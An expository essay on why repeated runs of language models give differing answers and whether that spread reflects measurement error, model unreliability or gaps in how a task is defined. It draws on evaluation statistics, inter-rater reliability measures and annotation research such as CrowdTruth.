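# Run-to-run variance in AI systems as evidence about how a task is defined

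## The argument, and three ways to read disagreement between runs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give different answers to the same request. Someone who asks for a list of bread types in five separate conversations will probably get five different lists of different lengths. A *run* is one complete attempt at a request, made with no memory of other attempts. The *spread* is how much the results of repeated runs differ, whatever the cause.

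Runs of an AI system on the same task may differ because the request didn't specify what a finished answer should contain. In that case, the variation between runs is information about the request, and averaging the results discards it. People who test AI systems mostly treat this variation as a nuisance. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, calls a run a "trial" and advises running several per task because single results are unstable. That makes sense when the task has a right answer.

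### Why identical requests give different answers

A language model produces text in small units called tokens: a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of option $i$, and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly the probabilities favour high scores. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-support system has four possible next steps after a message about a refund. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and they give these probabilities:

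| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

In ordinary use, the software then draws one option at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*. At temperature 1, the toy system would look up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and escalate in about 20. The model computes the next scores from the text with the drawn token added, so an early difference can change everything after it. The effect is larger in agents, systems that also search, run code and act on the results. Hydari and Iqbal point out that one different token in an agent can produce a different search query, whose results shape all the later steps.

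Repeated runs often differ even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the top-scoring token and so should produce the same text each time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and the other 8 with "New York City".

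The texts differed because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Servers process many users' requests together in batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order of addition. When Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected that order, all 1,000 texts came out the same.

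These tiny rounding differences matter mainly where the model's probability is divided among several tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them on several kinds of chip and found that they had a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Even so, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that in models that write out long reasoning before answering, small differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and change the accuracy of the answers. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, compared two runs of the same coding model at temperature 0 on 980 tasks, and 113 of them (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other.

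Sampling and rounding explain which answer a given run gave, but the disagreement over how to read spread is about why more than one answer was available. In the Feynman case, rounding led eight runs to the other answer, but it doesn't explain why both answers were acceptable. Both were acceptable because Queens is part of New York City and the prompt didn't specify how precisely to give a birthplace.

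### Two lists, one with an edge

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) describes open-ended tasks, such as dialogue and storytelling, as ones where a single prompt has many different, equally valid answers. In tasks that call for a list or a survey, the open question is often where to stop. A *task definition* is everything in the instructions that determines which results count as correct and complete. It may include a *completion boundary*, the point after which nothing more belongs in the answer. Anthropic observes that what counts as "comprehensive" depends on context, and that a market scan and a scientific report need different standards. The instruction "be comprehensive" therefore sets no boundary by itself.

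The task "List the countries of Europe" has a mostly fixed boundary. Fifty generally recognised sovereign states lie at least partly in Europe under one common definition or another. Kosovo has substantial but incomplete recognition, and four other self-governing territories, including Transnistria, have very little recognition. Whether Turkey, Kazakhstan and the states of the Caucasus count depends on where one draws the line between Europe and Asia. A careful answer could have from about 44 to 55 entries. But two people who disagree about the total can name the few entries they disagree about, and both would include countries such as France.

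"List the types of bread" has no such boundary. Rye and naan clearly belong, but it is unclear whether sourdough is a type of bread or a way of raising dough that many types share, whether a baguette and the thinner ficelle are two types or one, and whether banana bread counts. Nobody keeps an authoritative register, and a list of 30 is as finished as a list of 300. Bread also lacks a *counting rule*, which settles what is included and when two items are the same. This second difficulty rarely arises with countries, since nobody wonders whether Spain and Portugal are one entry or two.

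### Error, system or task

Suppose ten runs of each request give ten different lists. The *error reading* is that a correct answer exists and each list differs from it by some amount. For example, a list of European countries without Moldova is wrong, and combining several runs will probably correct the omission.

The *system reading* treats the spread as a fact about the model, which may lack the knowledge or have it but reproduce it unreliably. This overlaps with the error reading, because an unreliable model makes errors. But someone using the error reading wants to find the correct list, while someone using the system reading wants to know how far to trust the model.

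On the *task reading*, the runs differ because the instructions allow them to. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) gives an example from medical databases: "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" The phrase "over 18" could refer to a patient's age today or at diagnosis. Each *interpretation*, meaning each way of filling in what the instructions leave open, leads to a different database query. Two runs could therefore return different counts, each correct for its interpretation. The paper separates this ambiguity from the model's own instability because an ambiguous question should go back to the person who asked it, while an unstable answer needs human review.

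Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, put a similar distinction into mathematical form. They start from the expected loss of a prediction, roughly how badly one should expect it to do, and split it into three terms:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{specification} + \text{residual aleatoric} + \text{epistemic}$$

Specification uncertainty is how much the best possible prediction improves, on average, from learning what the asker meant. The paper's example is the question "Who won the race?", where the asker could equally well mean either of two races with different, well-known winners. The best prediction gives each winner a probability of one half, which is one bit of uncertainty. Once the asker names the race, the uncertainty falls to zero, so the whole bit was specification uncertainty. Residual aleatoric uncertainty is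 the chance that remains even when the question is clear, such as who will win a race tomorrow. Epistemic uncertainty is the extra loss from the model predicting less well than the best possible predictor. Asking for clarification reduces specification uncertainty, and improving the model reduces epistemic uncertainty. Neither reduces residual uncertainty, and the only way to avoid that risk is to decline to predict.

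The epistemic term corresponds fairly well to the system reading, and the specification term to the task reading. However, Vashurin and colleagues assume that the asker has a true intent which the prompt describes only in part. That assumption fits the examples of the race and the dermatitis patients. It fits the bread example much less well, because someone who types "list the types of bread" may have no cut-off in mind and would have to invent one if asked to clarify. The task reading therefore covers both prompts with several definite interpretations, one of which the asker meant, and prompts for which nobody ever drew a boundary.

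All of these kinds of disagreement can occur in one set of runs. For example, one list of European countries might omit Moldova, which is a mistake, while another includes Kosovo, which is a choice the request left open. Counting the differences between the lists combines the two, and separating them requires further tests, such as changing the instructions or the model.

### The argument in steps

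No single text states the whole argument for the task reading. Metrology, the science of measurement, supplies the opening premises. An early version of the conclusion comes from research on human annotators, the people who label data for machine learning. *Crowd Truth* held that disagreement on some labelling tasks reflects ambiguity in the material and is useful information. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, attacked the ideal of a single correct label behind the usual practice. That practice has lasted, and Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), in a review of data annotation research from 2020 to 2025, still criticise the habit of treating human disagreement as technical noise. For language models, the personal essay *AI Is Non-Deterministic* (2026) suggests, informally and without measurements, that variation is sometimes the signal that "there are multiple plausible ways to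 read the input".

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. A measurement error is a departure from a true or reference value, so without such a value there is nothing to depart from. This premise is conceptual.
2. Some tasks fix no such value. That such tasks can exist is a conceptual point, but whether a particular task is one of them needs checking.
3. A run that returns a finished answer to such a task must fill the gap itself. This is conceptual too.
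4. Different runs fill the gap differently, and this produces spread. This premise needs evidence.
5. So spread can be evidence that the task has a gap. How strong that evidence is depends on measurements.

The first premise follows the official usage. The international vocabulary of measurement, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains, defines *measurement error* as a measured value minus a reference value. The reference may be a value set by convention. Otherwise, the quantity must have a unique true value, or a set of true values so close together that the differences are negligible.

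For the second premise, JCGM's entry on *true quantity value* defines a true value as one consistent with the definition of the quantity. On one approach it describes, a quantity has a set of true values because its definition contains only limited detail. JCGM calls the resulting uncertainty *definitional uncertainty* and treats it as the practical minimum for any measurement of that quantity. Changing it requires a different definition, not better instruments. These entries concern physical quantities, and applying them to lists is an analogy, though it seems a close one. "Countries of Europe" leaves a narrow set of admissible totals, and adding "that are members of the United Nations" narrows it further. "Types of bread" leaves an enormous set, so the total has no single true value, although a list of breads that includes cheddar still contains an error.

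*Can LLMs finally do social science?*, an essay about using a model to track cultural themes over time, contrasts this task with tracking a satellite. Repeated measurements of a satellite are meant to converge on its real position, but "postmodernism" has no equivalent to find, because people made the category to talk about patterns in culture. The essay also reports a small test that used seven rewordings of one request for the main themes of American culture from 2020 to 2025. Some themes, such as epistemic fragmentation, appeared in all seven sets of results, while about 30–40% of themes were unique to one set. "Networked identity" ranked first in one set with a weight of 14.8%, and "ironic detachment" ranked first in another with 9.4%. The essay calls this variation unsatisfying, but no different from what happens when several social scientists analyse the same data. The figures are rough,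 since the prompts were reworded and another AI system wrote the comparison, but they suggest that a core of themes is stable while the rest vary, as one would also expect from repeated lists of types of bread.

The satellite contrast needs amending. People made countries too, but the list of European countries is nearly settled because governments and international bodies have largely decided which ones count. A category's origin matters less than whether anyone has fixed its boundary. Where someone has, that convention can serve as the reference value in JCGM's sense, and we can reasonably speak of error again.

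Premise 3 is nearly trivial, since every list stops somewhere. The exception is a model that asks what the user wants instead of filling the gap.

Premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument. It holds only as a tendency, because runs often fill a gap in the same way. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on short Python exercises whose descriptions left out information needed to settle the intended behaviour. Underspecification increased inconsistency on average, but for 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified exercises from one benchmark, depending on the setting, all ten programs that a model wrote behaved identically.

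How much the conclusion is worth then depends on a comparison, which Bayes' rule makes explicit:

$$\frac{P(\text{gap} \mid \text{spread})}{P(\text{no gap} \mid \text{spread})} = \frac{P(\text{gap})}{P(\text{no gap})} \times \frac{P(\text{spread} \mid \text{gap})}{P(\text{spread} \mid \text{no gap})}$$

Spread is evidence of a gap only to the extent that it is more common in tasks that have one. If well-defined tasks produce just as much spread, the last fraction equals one and we learn nothing about the task from the runs. Every task in *WatchPoint* had a definite pass or fail result, but a task can have one and still be poorly defined, so the flips don't necessarily show that well-defined tasks produce spread too. In its guide, Anthropic describes a task that requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, while the tests check for the file in one place. Runs that save it elsewhere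 fail, although they followed the instructions. Anthropic writes, "Ambiguity in task specifications becomes noise in metrics." Some of the 11.5% could have come from such gaps, but we can't tell how much from the pass rates alone.

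## Run-to-run spread as measurement error

Someone who tests a model usually wants to know how often it succeeds, not how it answers any particular question. So a checker scores each answer, typically 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the tester averages the scores. If the model gets 71% on one run and 74% on the next, the tester assumes that it has one underlying success rate and that noise moved both results slightly away from it. Statistics has good tools for estimating the size of this noise and reducing it.

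### Two sources of variance

A test score could have come out differently because the test might have contained other questions, or because the model might have given other answers to the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these with the law of total variance, a textbook result in probability. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If $A(x,\epsilon)$ is the score of one answer to question $x$, and $\epsilon$ stands for the random draws behind that answer, then

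$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[E_\epsilon[A]\big] + E_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

The *data variance*, $\operatorname{Var}_x[E_\epsilon[A]]$, measures how much the model's average score on a question varies from one question to the next. The *prediction variance*, $E_x[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]]$, measures how much scores vary between answers to the same question, averaged over all questions.

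Suppose a model answers one question on an invented two-question test correctly 90% of the time and the other 50% of the time, for an average of 70%. Each question's accuracy is 0.2 from that average, so the data variance is 0.04. A score that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for the first question and 0.25 for the second. The prediction variance is the average of the two, 0.17. The total variance is therefore 0.21, which equals $0.7 \times 0.3$. A model that answers both questions correctly 70% of the time has the same total, but all of it is prediction variance.

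Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had already applied this split to language models and recommended asking each question several times. Wang mainly added measurements of the two parts across many models and tests. Such measurements are hard to make on people because they remember their earlier answers, whereas a language model can start afresh every time.

### How much repetition helps

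Averaging $R$ independent runs of one problem divides the variance within that problem by $R$, but it does nothing about the fact that some problems are harder than others. One problem's average score therefore has variance $\sigma_b^2 + \mu_w/R$, where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between problems and $\mu_w$ is the average variance within a problem. Averaging over $N$ independently chosen problems then divides the whole expression by $N$:

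$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* to examine when extra runs are worthwhile. The formula's terms are Wang's data variance and prediction variance under other names.

Suppose a test has 100 problems, with a variance of 0.12 between problems and 0.08 between runs of the same problem. The standard error, which is the square root of the score's variance, measures how far chance typically moves the score. With one run per problem, it is $\sqrt{(0.12 + 0.08)/100}$, or about 4.5 percentage points. More runs per problem change the standard error as follows.

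| Runs per problem | Standard error, for problems of this kind | Standard error, for these 100 problems only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
| 2 | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 3.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Unlimited | 3.5 points | 0 |

Which column matters depends on the *estimand*, the exact quantity the tester wants to estimate. If the tester wants to know how well the model handles problems of this kind, the 100 problems are only a sample, and no number of runs on them brings the standard error below 3.5 points. Running 200 problems once each would give a standard error of 3.2, while running the original 100 twice takes the same number of runs and gives 4.0. If the tester only wants to know how well the model does on these 100 problems, the between-problem term drops out, and enough runs will make the estimate as precise as the tester likes.

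With 100 problems and five runs each, the standard error is 3.7 points for new problems and 1.3 points for the fixed set. Treating the 500 results as independent gives 2.0 points, which is too small for new problems and too large for the fixed set.

Zhou and colleagues found the same mistake, of about the same size, in real data. They ran 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site of automatically judged programming exercises, using two prompt wordings and five runs for each. For the typical model, the shortcut produced intervals about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

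They also found that repetition helped rather little. Even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most. The reason is that about 80% of the problems were ones that a given model passed in all five runs or failed in all five, so there was little variation within problems to average away. (The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance lying between problems, had a median of 0.74.) Repetition is still worth paying for when good new problems are expensive. If a problem costs $c_p$ to acquire and a run costs $c_g$, the number of runs that gives the most precision for a fixed budget is

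$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w\, c_p}{\sigma_b^2\, c_g}}$$

Five runs per problem would be best on their data if a new problem cost roughly 70 to 90 times as much as a run.

Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, so averaging over runs helped a lot. The apparent conflict with Zhou and colleagues arises mostly because they estimated how much repetition sharpens a single model's score, whereas Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, and subtracting one model's score from another's cancels that shared difficulty.

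Suppose two models have the variances in the example above, and their success rates on individual problems have a correlation of 0.9. The between-problem variance of the difference is then $2 \times 0.12 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.024$, while the within-problem variance doubles to 0.16. The standard error of the difference is 4.3 points with one run per problem and falls towards 1.5 as runs are added. Wang gives a similar calculation for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, a difference must reach about 12 points to be statistically significant if the tester uses single runs and treats the two scores as unrelated. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

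Temperature also contributes. Zhou and colleagues mostly used 0.3, which keeps answers fairly uniform, and they warn that their figures apply only to that setting. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total was about the same. So there is no general figure for how much of the spread is noise within a question, even for tests in which every question has a definite solution.

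### How large the spread is in practice

The best-known early measurements come from Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, which first appeared in 2024. They configured five commercially hosted models to be deterministic and ran each model ten times on each of eight tasks. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave consistent results on every task. They report agreement on the raw text separately from agreement on the final answer, since two runs can word the same answer differently.

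Newer language models still vary from run to run, even at temperature 0. In *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, Messina and Scotta (2026) propose a way to measure this variation. A real system's "background temperature" is the temperature at which an idealised system with no hidden randomness would give answers that vary as much as the real system's do at temperature 0. Messina and Scotta tried the method on models from the major providers.

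Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) wrote *Randomness In Large Language Models* for researchers who use models to produce data, such as sentiment classifications of company filings. Besides sampling and rounding, they list two causes of variation that these researchers may not think of. Some models process each piece of text with only some of their internal components, and the selection can vary. Providers also update models without announcing it, so two runs a month apart may use different systems. The paper advises researchers to treat outputs as "draws from a distribution rather than as fixed measurements", and examines how the variation affects statistical results calculated from the classifications.

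Agents doing longer tasks can vary much more than the LeetCode results suggest. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) tests coding assistants on 16 scenarios, each with a neutral simulated user and an irritable one, for a total of 32 test points. One mid-range model, GLM-5.1, went through the whole set five times. It passed the automatic checks in all five runs on 15 points, failed them in all five on one, and had mixed results on the other 16, half the total. The simulated user is also a language model, so its messages may have differed between runs and caused some of the variation.

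The overall quality index hardly moved, though, averaging 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94 across the five runs. In the published counts, 3 of the 16 unstable points passed once, 5 twice, 4 three times and 4 four times, which gives a within-point variance of about 0.13. Over 32 points, chance would then move the pass rate by about 6 percentage points from run to run. Because the pass rate is one of six equally weighted components, a change of that size moves the index by only about one point. The index can therefore stay stable even when many individual results do not. The same counts put the variance between points at about 0.07, so repetition could narrow an interval by about 40% here, compared with 14% for the LeetCode problems. The 40% figure is rough because it rests on only 32 points.

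Even very easy questions produce some spread. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, includes questions such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants. On a single attempt, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. When a family counted only if the model answered all four variants correctly on all four attempts, the same five averaged 85.8%. Among 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lowest score was 18.6%.

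The best models' scores drop less than they would if errors were independent. In that case, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers in a family right only about 61% of the time ($0.97^{16}$). The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in certain families, much as the LeetCode failures clustered in certain problems. The confidence intervals allow for this clustering because the benchmark's makers computed them by repeatedly resampling whole families, not single questions, as Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

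These figures probably overstate how unreliable models are on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. But the questions have definite answers that most people can find, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. A model that counts four mugs in one run and five in the next has miscounted at least once, and the question seems unlikely to be at fault. Cases like this are the strongest support for treating spread as error, and they are direct evidence that spread occurs even when the task definition has no gaps.

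### What the average assumes

All of these calculations need a checker with a fixed right answer for each item. Wang's formulas start from a function that scores an answer to a question and has the correct answer built in. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, and Wang leaves open whether the findings extend to other kinds of test. Zhou and colleagues rely on LeetCode's judge, which they note is imperfect because its hidden tests don't catch every faulty program and identical code can exceed the time limit on one submission but not on another.

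If the checker is sound, averaging scores across runs is the right approach. The tester wants to estimate the model's probability of success, each run's score equals that probability on average, and independent deviations tend to cancel over many runs. Averaging works even if the model's answers are bad, since a model that is always wrong has a success rate of zero and will get an average score of zero.

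The result is harder to interpret when a question has several reasonable readings and the checker accepts only one. In the dermatitis question, for example, "over 18" could refer to age today or at diagnosis. Suppose the checker accepts only age at diagnosis, and a model writes a flawless database query every time but uses that reading in only 40% of runs. Its success rate is 0.4, which measures how often it happens to agree with whoever wrote the checker, and its within-problem variance is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. A second model that always uses the checker's reading but writes a faulty query 60% of the time has the same success rate and variance. The law of total variance can't separate these cases, because the checker's ones and zeros don't record which reading a run used.

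Some tasks have no natural pass or fail result. Podivilov and colleagues give the example of writing documentation for a software project, which should be accurate, readable and suitably scoped. They have another language model grade the work against written criteria. The resulting scores can be averaged, but they depend on the grader. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same pairs of attempts, they chose different winners in 23% of comparisons. Each judge preferred its own model family, and the most subjective metric, how pleasant the assistant was to work with, contributed most to that preference. The standard deviation of 0.94 doesn't include this disagreement because the same judge graded all five runs. The spread can therefore be small under one grader even if different graders would define the task differently.

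Researchers also average answers directly, without scoring them first, and here the assumption matters even more. Suppose the database contains 400 dermatitis patients who are over 18 today, of whom 250 were over 18 when diagnosed. If half the runs return 400 and half return 250, the mean is 325, which is not the number of patients under either interpretation. More runs only make this mean look more trustworthy, because its standard error shrinks from about 24 after ten runs to about 2.4 after a thousand. The mean also depends on how often the model uses each interpretation. If another model used "over 18 today" in 80% of runs, its mean would approach 370, although the patients and the question are the same.

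Taking the most common answer avoids the meaningless middle value. It returns 400 or 250, and each is the answer to a real question, though not necessarily the one the asker meant.

The advice from Coqueret and colleagues to treat outputs as draws from a distribution applies whether or not there is a true value, but the mean of the distribution has a different meaning in each case. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models learn probability distributions because, in ordinary language, several continuations of a text can be correct at once, and a distribution can represent all of them and how plausible each is. If the distribution covers one correct answer and various mistakes, the average score measures how often the model is right. If it covers several correct answers, it is useful to report which answers occurred and how often, and then to ask what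 assumptions each one depends on.

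## What agreement between raters measures

Many professional judgments, such as marking an exam answer or deciding whether a comment is offensive, have no answer key. The usual substitute is to measure how far several people agree when they judge the same material. *Inter-rater reliability* is agreement between different judges, and *intra-rater reliability* is one judge's agreement with their own earlier judgments. Neither is the same as accuracy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that is reliable but wrong because it always reads two degrees too high.

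Researchers now apply statistics for agreement between raters to repeated runs of AI systems. Whether this works depends on what the statistics measure and how closely a run resembles a rater.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Two raters who say "yes" to nearly everything will usually agree, even if neither looks at the material. Cohen's kappa, the standard correction for two raters, is

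$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own overall rate of "yes" but answered at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 comments. If each says "yes" to 50, chance agreement is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, and kappa is $0.3/0.5 = 0.60$. If each says "yes" to 90, chance agreement is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and kappa is $-0.02/0.18$, or about −0.11. Kappa is negative in the second case, despite the 80% agreement, because all 80 agreements are on "yes". Each rater says "no" to ten comments, but no comment gets a "no" from both.

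Kappa can also be imprecise when most items fall into one category. In a worked example from MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, chance agreement was 0.86 and kappa was 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.99.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two raters:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can be calculated even when some ratings are missing, and the analyst can choose how much weight to give each kind of disagreement. On an exam, a difference of three marks can count for more than a difference of half a mark, whereas plain kappa treats them the same.

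### High reliability with changing answers

For numerical scores the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all variance that lies between items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

The invented 100-problem test in the previous section had a variance of 0.12 between problems and 0.08 within them, so its ICC is $0.12/0.20 = 0.6$. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting the ICC for AI agents alongside accuracy. Two agents might both succeed 73% of the time, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. The first mostly passes the same tasks on every run, while the tasks the second passes differ from run to run.

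The ICC is a ratio, though, so it depends on how much the items differ as well as on how steady the answers are. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested small AI models on marking handwritten university exams. The test set had 291 criteria, several per answer, each worth between half a mark and 4 marks. One model, InternVL3, marked them all five times at temperature 0.7. Its ICC was 0.874, which is good by common guidelines, but it gave the same mark in all five runs on only 49.8% of the criteria.

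Both figures can be true because most of the changes were small. The standard deviation across the five runs averaged about a quarter of a mark, and marks for different criteria differed far more than that. An ICC of 0.874 means that the variance between criteria was about seven times the variance between runs on the same criterion. Some of the difference between criteria comes from the marks available rather than from the students, since a criterion worth 4 marks will tend to receive more than one worth half a mark. The two measures can also rank models differently. Pixtral had a higher ICC than Qwen2.5-VL (0.862 against 0.790) but repeated its marks exactly on fewer criteria (36.4% against 41.9%).

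The same problem affects one of the main results from Mustahsan and colleagues. They ran two search agents 64 times on each of the hardest questions in GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. An agent based on GPT-4o averaged 6.6% with an ICC of 0.304, and one based on GPT-5 averaged 44.2% with an ICC of 0.629. Mustahsan and colleagues read the higher ICC as greater consistency, but the GPT-4o agent was more repeatable, because it nearly always failed. The total variance of a pass-or-fail score is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.062 for the GPT-4o agent and 0.247 for the GPT-5 agent. Multiplying by $1 - \text{ICC}$ gives the variance within questions, about 0.043 and 0.092. The chance that two runs on the same question get different scores is twice that, or roughly 9% for the GPT-4o agent and 18% for the GPT-5 agent.

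Mustahsan and colleagues list ambiguous task specifications among the sources of variance within a question and note that benchmarks rarely quantify this source. The ICC uses only the two variances in the law of total variance, so it can't quantify this source either.

### Disagreement as information

None of these coefficients explains why raters disagree. Aroyo and Welty write that low agreement in data labelling was traditionally taken to mean that the task was poorly defined or the annotators poorly trained. They objected to the usual remedy of adding rules until agreement rose. They found that more precise guidelines removed disagreement but didn't improve quality. The rules of one labelling project required annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky had come "here" to escape the chaos in the capital counted as placing her in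 the capital, although on one clear reading she had left it.

The CrowdTruth method gives the same sentence to a group of people and keeps all their answers. In the main experiments, workers read medical sentences with two highlighted terms and chose the relation between them, such as "treats", "prevents" or "causes". Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus. Another sentence said that antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War, so people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. Some workers chose "treats" for this sentence and others chose "prevents".

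CrowdTruth turns these choices into a clarity score for each sentence. The score is the number of votes for the most popular relation, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts. If ten workers all choose the same relation, the score is 1. If they split five and five, it is $5/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.71. Aroyo and Welty found that the distribution of answers settled at about 15 workers per sentence, though they expected that number to vary by subject.

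Disagreement in this scheme can come from the worker, the sentence or the set of relations on offer. A worker who keeps disagreeing with everyone else, even on clear sentences, is probably careless. If reliable workers split on one sentence, the sentence is probably vague. If hardly any sentence expresses a relation clearly, the relation may be badly defined. In one batch of 30 sentences, the most popular choice was "other", which suggested that the list of relations didn't suit the sentences. A good worker will look bad after a run of vague sentences, so *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) makes the scores for workers, sentences and relations depend on one another.

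The set of relations is part of what this reference calls the task definition, so CrowdTruth already includes a version of the idea that disagreement can be evidence about how a task is defined. But it can separate the sources of disagreement only because many workers judge many sentences using the same relations. Ten runs of one model on one request don't allow that comparison.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term *human label variation* for plausible variation between annotators. This variation can arise because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, people genuinely disagree, or several answers are correct. The term excludes errors such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right.

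Keeping the variation costs money, because each item needs more raters. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) estimated how many, using simulations fitted to real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety and job-related tweets. They simulated one model that drew its answers from the same distribution as the human raters and another that drew from a distribution mixed with noise, then tested how many ratings it takes to detect the difference. More items are generally the better use of the budget when the metric compares only majority answers, but metrics that compare whole distributions benefit from more raters per item, often more than ten. A total of about 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough for every dataset on at least one metric. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

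Five runs of an AI model may be enough to find its most common answer. But if the model adopts a certain interpretation one time in ten, five runs will miss it 59% of the time ($0.9^5$), and twenty runs 12%.

### Mistakes and legitimate variation

Plank described telling errors from real variation as an important and largely overlooked challenge. The most direct approach since then has been to ask the annotators again. *EVADE* (2025) and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) both draw on the VariErr dataset, for which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences. They decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for each label. Two months later the same people reviewed everyone's labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it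 now rejected it, and as valid if they stood by it, even when others had chosen differently.

Chew and colleagues use these data to split disagreement into four parts. Some items are hard for everyone, some annotators have stable tendencies (such as being strict), and anyone can have a momentary lapse. The fourth part is interpretation, which they write as

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the meaning of item $j$ that annotators share, and $\delta_{ij}$ is annotator $i$'s stable deviation from it. Under this model, two people can therefore give different labels without either making a mistake.

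Chew and colleagues found that the odds of a label differing from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items, but the odds of annotators later rejecting their own label were about a third lower. Annotators seem to have disagreed most with one another on the items where they were most willing to stand by their own labels. Both results need some caution because the ambiguous items were identified from the annotations themselves.

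Chew and colleagues also propose a test of whether a task has one truth or several. If it has one, the item should mainly determine whether a judge accepts a label. If it has several, certain pairs of annotators should consistently accept or reject each other's labels. In VariErr, the variance was 0.94 between items, 1.16 between judges and 0.23 between particular pairings. They conclude that several individual truths describe the data better than a single shared one.

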